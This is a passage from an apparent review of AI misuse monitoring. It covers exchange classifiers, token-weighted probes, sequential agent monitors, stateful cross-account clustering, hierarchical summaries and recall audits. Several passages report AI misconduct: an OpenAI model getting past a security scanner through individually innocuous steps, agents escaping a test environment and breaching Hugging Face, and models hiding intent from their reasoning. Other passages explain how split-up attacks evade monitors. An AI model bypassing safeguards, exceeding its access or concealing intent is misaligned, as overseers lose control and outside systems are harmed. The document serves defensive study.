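Most of the differences are trade-offs between missing malicious conversations and flagging harmless ones. Flash misses about half as many malicious conversations as the selected probe but flags nearly twice as many harmless ones, so its advantage here is smaller than its miss rate alone suggests. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't fully solve the problem of multi-turn conversations.

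### Reading the answer with the question

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found attacks that exploited this separation. Some requests could be recognised as harmful only after the model had begun to answer, and some answers looked harmless without the question.

They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then checks the response in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt still in context. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges.

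In the tests with paid attackers, the change roughly halved the rate of serious failures, from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000, and monitoring cost 50% more. The difference could easily be luck. If both systems had the same underlying failure rate, the 15 failures would split at least this favourably for the new system about 25% of the time.

In the same comparison, four attacks on the separate classifiers got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier also refused less production traffic (0.038% compared with 0.073%), so its robustness didn't come from refusing more.

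But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading question and answer together. The two systems protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though the researchers think this difference matters little. More seriously, the new system uses a larger model to read the outputs, which is also why it needs more compute. Some of the improvement may come from using a stronger model.

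Attacks that depend on this gap make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly, and two such attacks reduced this to 32% and 49%. The need for the parts to remain useful therefore gives some protection, but the amount varies between attacks, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce performance less.

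### A harmless opening and a harmful ending

To stop a harmful answer before it is complete, a probe has to score the exchange at every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two training exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's estimate towards 50%. A first-stage filter trained this way would escalate many ordinary conversations just because harmful ones sometimes begin the same way.

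Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training loss, the penalty that the probe learns to minimise, so that some tokens count far more than others:

loss = sum over tokens of (weight × ordinary penalty at that token)

weight of token t = e^(zₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(z/τ) over all tokens)

Here zₜ is the probe's estimated log odds of harm at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one stray score can't dominate. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

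In an exchange with four scored points, the probe's log odds might be −3, −3, −3 and +3, which means a 5% chance of harm at each of the first three points and 95% at the last. The last point gets 99% of the weight.

| Correct label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.30 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 0.80 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe now gets almost no penalty for calling the opening harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the penalty for the one confident false alarm is nearly four times as large as before. This suits a monitor that reads a response as the model writes it, since a single flag can block everything that follows.

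The weighting and the averaging each lowered the share of attacks that got past the probe, and the two together worked best. When the probe used activations from every layer of the model, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The researchers cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the figure doesn't cover exchanges nearly as long as those on which the Gemini probes failed.

### Following an agent step by step

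An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, writes a message or uses a tool such as a web browser, and then reads the result. A harmful goal can therefore be spread over many requests and actions. To address this problem, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors in 2025. These language models read messages as they arrive and estimate, after each one, how likely it is that the requests so far serve a harmful goal.

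Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations, including the prompts from that work. Their benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts. The most relevant here are based on 582 harmful goals from Chen and colleagues' data, each spread over three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tools.

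Most monitors did well at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Pramod and colleagues also examined when each monitor raised its first flag. They define a harm window that runs from the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful to the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early to justify an interruption, and one at message 71 would be too late to prevent the harm. For goals spread over several requests, the median window was ten messages long.

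The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far, for the intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far, for the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
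| Quotations that a first model call extracts from everything so far | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
| User and tool messages so far (Chen and colleagues' basic prompt) | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

Reading the whole conversation cuts the share of missed transcripts from 22% to about 4%, which is good evidence for analysing more than one message at a time. A monitor that reads single messages still catches 78% of these cases, because the agent usually does something recognisably harmful along the way, in many transcripts several requests before the goal is within reach. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much such a monitor would miss in cases where no single message looks harmful.

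The monitors place their first flag poorly, and nearly all the misplaced flags come too early. On Chen and colleagues' dataset, any flag up to the request that makes the goal achievable counts as correct, so this weakness wouldn't show in the scores. Some of the early flags are near misses. The monitor that judges the tasks together often flags the user's message just before the agent acts on it, and after an adjustment for this, it does about as well as the monitor that judges actions. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the results of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds for the window results on the same transcripts they scored. With thresholds from separate data, the share of first flags inside the window fell by about 12 points on average.

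An early flag from a first-stage filter does much less harm than one from a monitor that blocks the user, because it only triggers a closer check. However, the strong classifier may then process an unfinished transcript, correctly find nothing wrong and clear it. This can lead to a miss unless the operator allows the conversation to reach the strong classifier again later.

The monitors that judge actions also flagged transcripts that contained no harmful action. With most of the models tested, they flagged 28–48% of transcripts in which the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful step.

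A monitor that reads the whole conversation can still fail if it judges the wrong thing. In another part of the benchmark, the harmful instruction comes from a tool's output instead of from the user. There, the monitor that judges the intent of the tasks fell to an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the one that judges the agent's actions reached 0.985. The harmless transcripts also contain planted instructions, but the agent ignores them, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction itself flags both harmful and harmless transcripts. An operator might reasonably want to know about the ignored instructions, but the test counts those flags as false alarms.

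A single model wrote all the agent messages that Pramod and colleagues added. When a goal was spread over several requests, AI raters decided where its window opened. Two models labelled 40 transcripts and chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time. The main tests used fixed examples, and nobody was trying to get past the monitors, so the recall figures don't measure how well the monitors catch people who adapt.

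### The price of reading more

In a 70-message conversation, a sequential monitor that rereads everything after each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 70 = 2,485 messages, about 35 times as many as one that waits until the end. Operators can avoid much of this rereading by storing the computation for text the monitor has already read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do this to limit the computation the exchange classifier needs.

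Repeated verdicts also increase the chance of a false alarm, as in the earlier example of an account with 25 scores. If a filter escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent, it will escalate at least one exchange in 64% of harmless conversations with 20 exchanges.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a task unrelated to misuse. They gave eight language models 237 worked solutions to difficult physics questions and asked them to find the first false step. In one condition, the models judged each step in order, without seeing later steps, and the whole solution was flagged if they judged any step false.

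The weakest monitor by this measure, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions, and the strongest, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged about 3%. If a solution has ten steps and false alarms are independent across steps, false alarm rates of 16% and 0.3% per step would produce these figures. The step-by-step procedure isn't the only cause of DeepSeek V4 Flash's false alarms. The model also let almost none of the faulty solutions pass when it read them whole, which suggests that it flags very readily.

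On average, the monitors missed 42% of faulty solutions when they gave a verdict at each step and 38% when they read the whole solution at once. Yeadon and colleagues note that the step-by-step condition changes several things at once, including removing later context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live monitoring on the miss rate.

Longer inputs can make a language model more likely to miss the signal, as they do with a probe. In the Gemini tests, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of attacks in short inputs and 55% in very long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% in short inputs and 6% in very long ones. A cascade usually runs its weakest model first, and that model is the most likely to miss attacks in long inputs.

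One possible remedy is to shorten the text before judging it. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the monitor that placed its first flag best extracts quotations and then scores only those quotations. It needs two model calls for each of the agent's messages, and like a cascade, it can miss signals because the scoring step never reads what the extraction step leaves out.

### Long-running agents at OpenAI

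OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Many of the company's safety controls judged individual actions, blocking some and asking the user to approve others. In one case, a security scanner stopped the model from accessing other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then got past the scanner through several steps that each looked acceptable, although nobody would have approved the result.

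OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. When the model appears to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low severity, but it gives no rates. The model also doesn't repeat the same actions in every replay, so the test is rough.

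The scanner case is a less clear example of a combined signal than it first appears, because the model said openly, in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was working around the scanner. Each action may have looked innocent on its own, but a filter could have found the intention in a single passage of the reasoning. As with the dates in the bank example, whether a signal counts as combined depends on what the record contains. This evidence is available only while models write their intentions down, and a model that leaves its intention to cheat out of its reasoning is harder to monitor, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

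By late October 2026 OpenAI had extended the system. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system's layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains what each one reads. Probes first screen the model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent can read transcripts from across the monitored agent's successive context windows. A context window is the text an agent can work with at one time.

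Traffic from the training runs of the most advanced models and from internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the language-model reviewer. According to NDTV Profit, the reviewer runs on this traffic after every turn, and again each time an agent replaces its earlier work with a summary to free up space. The timing of the second check makes sense because details the summary omits are no longer in the text the agent works from.

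OpenAI tested the new layers on a recording of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. No independent validation of this result has appeared. An escape from an isolated environment is conspicuous, so the test is better evidence that the monitors detect quickly than that they can combine faint signals.

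In this design, each layer examines more activity than the one below it. The investigating agent can connect events that are far apart, but only in cases the reviewer has already flagged based on recent activity. If the parts of a harmful sequence are too far apart for the reviewer to see together, and each looks ordinary where it occurs, the reviewer has no reason to flag the case.

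## Combining evidence across sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads a whole conversation still can't detect a harmful combination whose parts are in different conversations. To catch it, an operator has to keep evidence from one session or account and use it when judging another.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but only the group's software kept track of the whole operation. That software gave separate instances of Claude technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

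In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. In Anthropic's own, slightly different account, the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection, and investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic also says that it detected suspicious activity first and explained it later.

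At its peak the operation made several requests a second, so the first clue may have been the amount or pace of activity. That would be a marginal signal at the account level. Joining the sessions was probably more useful for working out what the activity was and who else was involved. A slower operation might not have given investigators that clue.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the same operating model has spread to every type of actor the company's team investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

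### Adding up suspicion across accounts

Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor that looks for such operations while they are under way. It handles each new request in six steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is a small language model, reads the request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
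3. The system compares this list with the centre of every existing cluster of requests, whichever accounts they came from. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is near enough.
4. The cluster keeps a buffer of suspicious entries, sorted by score and without duplicates.
5. The system adds up the k largest scores in the buffer. If the total passes a threshold, and at least k earlier entries are above a minimum score, it calls a second language-model check. It also calls the check when the new request looks suspicious by itself, but not suspicious enough to refuse.
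6. The second check reads the new request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, and allows or refuses the request. Its instructions treat similar signs from several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

In an invented example, k is 3, the minimum score is 0.4 and the threshold is 1.5. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. A filter that escalates only items above 0.8 would drop all three. In the cluster, their scores add up to 1.6, which is above the 1.5 threshold, so when a fourth related request arrives, the second check reads it with the other three.

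The clusters reduce the computation needed to check each new request. With a million stored transcripts, checking a request against every one takes a million comparisons, and regrouping all the transcripts each time would take far more. If the transcripts form 5,000 clusters, the system can compare the request with each cluster instead, which takes only 5,000 short calculations.

### Results in simulated traffic

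Brown and colleagues used 50 attack tasks in which an agent system divided a hacking problem among separate accounts. They hid the transcripts among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations from coding and web agents, and drew five fresh samples of the harmless conversations. They compared their monitor with a standard one that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but read one conversation at a time. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

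| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser setting | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85% | 9.0% |

With the larger background, keeping state raised recall by 11 percentage points at the same false positive rate, or halved false alarms at the same recall. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, because few needed the second check.

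Brown and colleagues also report that the stateful monitor detects campaigns about 30% earlier than the standard one. With the larger background, their measure of time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. They score a missed campaign as if it had been detected at its end, so some of this gain comes from missing fewer campaigns. The stateful monitor caught 85% of campaigns, compared with 68% for the standard one. The gain therefore overstates how much sooner the stateful monitor reacts to a campaign that both would catch.

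The false positive rates are high for a monitor that refuses requests. At a rate of 1.47%, it would refuse requests in about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. Anthropic's production cascade refused 0.05% of traffic, roughly a thirtieth of that rate, although its figure is a share of exchanges rather than conversations. An operator could instead use the stateful monitor to trigger a closer investigation, where such a rate would be easier to accept.

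The researchers say that the advantage narrows as the background grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because its recall figures for the two backgrounds come with different false positive rates. It does show that the task gets harder, since catching about 85% of campaigns meant refusing around 3% of harmless conversations with the smaller background and 4.3% with the larger one. Even with the larger background, about 1% of conversations are harmful, a hundred times the prevalence in the example of the operator with a million exchanges a day.

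Larger clusters are more likely to trigger the second check by chance. If 1% of the harmless requests in a cluster score above the minimum, and five such requests are enough to trigger the check, a cluster with 100 harmless requests will trigger it by chance 0.3% of the time, and a cluster with 1,000 will do so 97% of the time. The operator can raise the minimum score or make the clusters tighter, but a higher minimum ignores more of the faint evidence, and tighter clusters are more likely to separate the parts of one operation.

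Six testers who could see the scores and clusters then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They found that related requests could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the second check. They also found that ambiguous entries stayed in the buffers too long and caused false alarms. The final version therefore consults several related clusters for each request.

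The testers also found, to the researchers' surprise, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related activity built up across sessions. This happened because people tried variations of the same attack from different accounts, and the design is best at detecting repetition.

### Parts that look ordinary or have little in common

In pure interactions such as the coin flips, each part scores the same as ordinary traffic, so the minimum score excludes both parts even if they land in the same cluster. Lowering the minimum enough to include them would also let in nearly all other traffic.

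Grouping by similarity can also separate requests that matter only in combination. A request to change an address and a request for a new bank card have little in common as texts, so a system that groups by meaning would put the first with thousands of other address changes and the second with thousands of other card requests. The bank in the earlier example can connect them because both carry the same customer's number, but requests from different accounts have no such number in common.

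Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say their monitor helps when the fragments of an attack leave enough repeated, semantically related evidence, but does not solve distributed misuse.

### How radar adds up faint returns

Track-before-detect, a method engineers use to find faint moving objects, is an older solution to the problem of the minimum score. The usual method, detect-before-track, applies a threshold to each frame and then joins the detections into tracks. Track-before-detect instead adds up the raw signal from many frames along each possible path before deciding whether an object is there. *A Unified Analysis for Dynamic Programming Track-Before-Detect Algorithms* (2025) explains that detect-before-track is infeasible when signals are weak, because single frames produce too many false positives and false negatives. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System*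 (2025) applies track-before-detect to coastal radar.

When an object's path is known, this helps for the same reason as adding up the 25 faint scores in the earlier example. But a boat's path usually isn't known. If the boat can stay where it is or move to any of eight neighbouring cells of the radar picture between frames, there are about 200 trillion possible paths over 16 frames from each starting cell. Some of them will have a high total by luck, so the threshold has to rise. Dynamic programming at least makes the search practical. For each cell, the computer stores only the best total of any path ending there, which it updates at each frame by comparing the nine possible previous cells.

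The operator knows which requests came from a single account, so it can add up all their scores without a threshold, as one could add up the signals from a boat on a known path. Across accounts, the operator doesn't know which requests belong together, and it has no law of motion to limit where the next part can come from. Brown and colleagues use clusters instead, on the assumption that related requests resemble each other. But their monitor ignores scores below a minimum, so it loses some of the evidence that track-before-detect would use.

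### Summaries of summaries

Another way to keep evidence is to record what happened in each interaction, whether or not it looked suspicious. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer.

One example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, but a record of many interactions can show the difference.

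The system works in two stages. A language model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers the user's intent and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a harm level and cites particular interactions so a human reviewer can check the originals.

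A summary can keep a record of a harmless-looking action for later comparison, which a suspicion score cannot. It can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, although its instructions did not explicitly cover them.

Staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% at least "mostly" accurate and 98% at least "mostly" complete. These are good results, given that summarizing can discard more than 99% of the text.

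A summary is a first-stage filter too, however, and the raters judged its completeness one interaction at a time. If a detail matters only in combination with another session, a rater who sees one session has no reason to notice its omission. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence that summaries preserve combined signals. Even if it did apply, and omissions were independent, the summaries would preserve all the parts of a five-part case only about 90% of the time.

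Sumers and colleagues call the quality of the second-stage reports "harder to measure". Reviewers read each report first, then read the original interactions if they agreed that the report suggested a violation. They found the reports highly reliable, but this procedure is much better at finding false alarms than at finding harmful users whose reports looked innocent. The researchers measured precision and recall against the reviewers' judgements but did not publish the figures.

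The method also requires a language model to read everything, so it loses the savings of a cheap first stage. The second stage costs little by comparison, since it reads only summaries. This may be reasonable for one risky feature, but monitoring all of a developer's traffic this way would be expensive.

### What to keep from each session

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps an inventory of the capabilities the assistant has supplied to each user, which is much less information than a summary. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of harm requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and adds any listed capabilities they supplied to the user's inventory. The system flags the user once the inventory covers a large enough share of the list for any one harm.

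This scheme can in principle catch a combination whose parts each look harmless, but only if an expert has already listed the combination and all the parts come from one user ID.

Isak and Dressman compared three methods on 336 scenarios. A model that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the harmful ones. A model that read the 20 messages most similar to known harms, chosen from all the user's sessions, caught 72.0%, and the inventory caught 75.0%. About 95% of each method's flags were correct.

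The increase from 45% to over 70% is good evidence for looking across sessions. If half of the scenarios were harmful, the last two methods differ by only five cases, which is too few to say that the inventory is better, and the inventory flagged six of 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. At that rate, an operator with 40,000 accounts would flag more than 1,400 users, although some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

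An inventory whose entries never expire also produces more false alarms as users accumulate sessions. Suppose a harm requires five capabilities and an ordinary session has a 1% chance of supplying each one, independently. After 100 sessions, 10% of harmless users have all five. After 500 sessions, 97% do. An expiry date would reduce these false alarms, but the system would miss harmful combinations that take longer to assemble.

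*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether it is safer to keep everything and have a capable model read it all. The test used 26 harmful scenarios, each spread over 20 to 40 sessions. In the harder version, another model had rewritten most of the sessions that looked harmful on their own. Every row of the table used a judge from the same model family.

| What the judge reads | Caught, original version | Caught, harder version | Difficult harmless scenarios flagged |
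|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full record of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 highest-ranked entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The judge that read the full record did no better than the judge that read one session at a time. In the harder version, it found five scenarios that the single-session judge missed, but missed six that the single-session judge found. Azarafrooz thinks the harmless text diluted the signal. Length limits don't explain the result, because the longest record filled only about 15% of the model's context window.

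The short memory did best, but the test is small and its author works for a security company, Intrinsec AI. In the harder version, the short memory and the full record gave different verdicts on eight harmful scenarios, and the short memory was right about seven. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The result is more believable because Isak and Dressman's 20-message method, a version of the same idea, also did much better than judging each session alone.

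The memory ranks messages by how surprising each one is, so it can still drop a message that looks ordinary but matters in combination with others. In one scenario that could be detected from the full record, the rewritten messages no longer ranked high enough to stay in memory.

### When harmless people look coordinated

An operator has to decide which accounts belong together before combining evidence across them. Social-media researchers have long grouped accounts that share the same links or hashtags, or post at nearly the same time. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of information operations on Telegram, language models remove much of this overlap because they can paraphrase every message in a campaign differently. Comparing embeddings is less sensitive to wording, but it also groups unrelated people who ask about the same thing.

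False links are likely because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. An operator with 40,000 active accounts has about 800 million pairs. A test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 800 false links each time the operator ran it on every pair.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) measured how well an operator can detect model copying from the text of requests alone. In model copying, someone collects a model's answers through many accounts to train another model on them. Khilar inserted such campaigns into real chat traffic and used a monitor that looked each week for groups of accounts whose topics shifted together. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught the simplest campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier weeks, monitors that scored each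 account separately caught almost none.

Higher criticism, a method for detecting rare and weak signals among many scores, was one of the alternatives in those earlier weeks. It caught at most 1% of the campaigns and raised false alarms in 7.5% of weeks instead of the intended 1%. Donoho and Jin warned of this practical difficulty, which arises here because users' behaviour is neither independent nor stable from week to week.

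The group monitor detects coordination but not its purpose. When Khilar simulated harmless users running a standard maths test from 3 or 10 accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as for real copying. A customer evaluating a model could easily behave like these simulated users.

More data or a better classifier can't always solve this. Suppose that a share π of weeks contains a harmless group whose requests follow exactly the same pattern as the campaign's. If the monitor catches the campaign with probability p, it must also flag the harmless group with probability p, which causes false alarms in at least π × p of weeks. If the operator allows false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

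p ≤ α/π

If harmless lookalikes appear in 10% of weeks and the false-alarm limit is 1%, a monitor that relies only on the requests can catch at most 10% of such campaigns. To catch more, the operator would need other evidence that separates the campaigns from the lookalikes, such as payment or network records.

The campaigns in Khilar's tests were also very conspicuous, each making up 14–50% of the monitored accounts. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up only 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive and also kept to its intended false-alarm rate.

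Content may be more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method recovered 96–100% of the campaign. However, this test used ideal thresholds and assumed that the operator knew how many accounts to look for. In the espionage case, Anthropic similarly noticed suspicious activity first and found the full set of accounts afterwards.

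In Brown and colleagues' design, a false link can lead the system to refuse a harmless request partly because of what strangers have written, and the user can't see or contest that evidence. Banning a group of linked accounts on the same basis would be much worse. The case for human review is therefore stronger for decisions that rely on such links than for ordinary refusals, which depend on the user's own words.

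### Privacy and storage

A stateful monitor must keep some record of traffic it has classified as harmless for as long as the operator wants to be able to connect related pieces, whereas an ordinary filter needs no record of the items it drops. Brown and colleagues' second check goes further by putting conversations from different users into one prompt.

Sumers and colleagues note that having people read traffic that no classifier flagged raises privacy concerns. Anthropic gives its summaries the same access controls as the original conversations, and only its Safeguards team uses the hierarchical system. These rules are sensible, but they only limit who sees the record and don't make it less revealing.

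An operator can reduce the intrusion by storing a summary instead of a transcript, or reduce it further by storing only a list of yes-or-no capabilities. But a later check can find fewer combinations in a record that contains less. Magnet's inventory can reveal only harms that its experts anticipated, so a full transcript could help an investigator with other harms.

Storing ordinary chat is cheap. A million exchanges a day, averaging 2,000 tokens at about four bytes each, take up 8 gigabytes a day, or 240 gigabytes a month. A 1,000-number embedding for each exchange would add about 4 gigabytes a day. Agent transcripts can be much longer, but even a fiftyfold increase would be manageable for a large AI developer.

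Collecting the right records is harder. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that logs need to cover retrieved documents and tool outputs as well as prompts, and that this data may pass through several companies' systems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that current frameworks for deploying agents lack the infrastructure to track normal behaviour across sessions.

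### Use on live traffic

Developers combine evidence across accounts but publish little about how well it works. After the espionage case, Anthropic said it was prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks and developing new ways to investigate large distributed operations. No recall or false-alarm figures for these systems appear to be public. No one appears to have independently replicated Brown and colleagues' results or tested their monitor on a developer's live traffic.

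In a later analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, and Anthropic summarised each one. It then extended its probes to look for high-risk behaviour that comparing the accounts had revealed. A first-stage filter can thus be extended to detect patterns that investigators find by comparing many accounts, as long as those patterns leave some trace in a single exchange.

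## How missed cases are measured

A list of caught cases, such as Anthropic's 832 banned accounts, can't show how many others went undetected. To measure a filter's recall, an operator has to look for harm in the traffic the filter dropped.

### Verification bias

Nobody normally examines dropped exchanges, so the only harmful exchanges on record are those the filter escalated. Dividing the harmful exchanges the filter caught by those on record therefore gives a recall of 100%, even if the filter dropped nine out of ten harmful exchanges.

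Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors mostly perform biopsies on patients whose scans look abnormal, so they seldom learn about the diseased patients whose scans looked normal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found |
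|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of the 55 with the disease, or 91%. Begg and Greenes devised the standard correction, which assumes that patients without a biopsy have the disease as often as patients with the same scan result who had one:

- diseased patients with an abnormal scan: 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67
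- diseased patients with a normal scan: 400 × 5/40 = 50
- corrected recall: 67/(67 + 50) ≈ 57%

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the correction fails when doctors use information other than the scan result to choose who gets a biopsy. If the 40 patients with normal scans had a biopsy because of worrying symptoms, disease is probably rarer among the other 360, which would make 57% too low. An operator would make the same mistake by reviewing only the dropped exchanges that drew complaints and applying their rate of harm to all dropped traffic. A random audit avoids this because it selects exchanges at random from everything the filter dropped.

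Even with a random audit, the correction is unstable when misses are rare. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They also describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. They calculate that a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

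### What a clean audit can show

Suppose a filter escalates 50,000 of a million items and 95 of those prove harmful. A reviewer then reads a random sample of 5,000 of the 950,000 dropped items and finds none harmful.

If a share p of dropped items is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if all n sampled items are harmless, the operator can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Here the sample is 5,000 items, so the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which allows up to 570 misses among the 950,000 dropped items. With 95 harmful items caught, recall could be as low as 95/(95 + 570), or 14%.

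| Dropped items audited, all harmless | Misses still possible | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 570 | 14% |
| 50,000 | 57 | 63% |
| 270,000 | 11 | 90% |

An audit of 5,000 items that finds nothing harmful is weak evidence that a filter works, because good and bad filters are both likely to produce this result. If the filter had dropped ten harmful items, the audit would find none of them 95% of the time. If it had dropped 100, which would put its recall at only 49%, the audit would still find none of them 59% of the time.

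The rule of three slightly overstates the sample needed when the audit covers a large part of the pool. An exact calculation shows that auditing about 226,000 items, or 24% of the dropped traffic, would be enough to show 90% recall if all of them were clean. But a filter that had dropped only five harmful items, for a true recall of 95%, would fail this audit about three-quarters of the time.

An operator can spread the work over time. By reading 5,000 randomly chosen dropped items a day, they would reach 270,000 in 54 days. The conclusion would hold as long as the filter and the traffic stayed much the same over that period.

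The operator can't avoid this by studying the escalated items more closely, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They compare the real situation with a hypothetical one in which the escalated items are the same but every dropped item is harmful. A method that uses labels only for escalated items gives the same result in both, so any upper limit it puts on the misses must hold even if every dropped item is harmful.

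To rule out m misses among N dropped items, an audit needs on the order of N/m labels, even if it uses earlier results to choose each item. Better sampling therefore can't reduce the work much unless the operator assumes something about where the misses are.

An audit's guarantees hold only if the operator fixes the filter before looking at the audit labels. If engineers retrain the filter on a miss the audit found, they need a fresh sample to measure the new version.

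### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have the same problem when a lawsuit requires a company to hand over all its relevant documents. A keyword search or classifier selects documents from perhaps millions, and reviewers read only those. Elusion is the share of the unread documents that are relevant, and an elusion test estimates it from a random sample of them.

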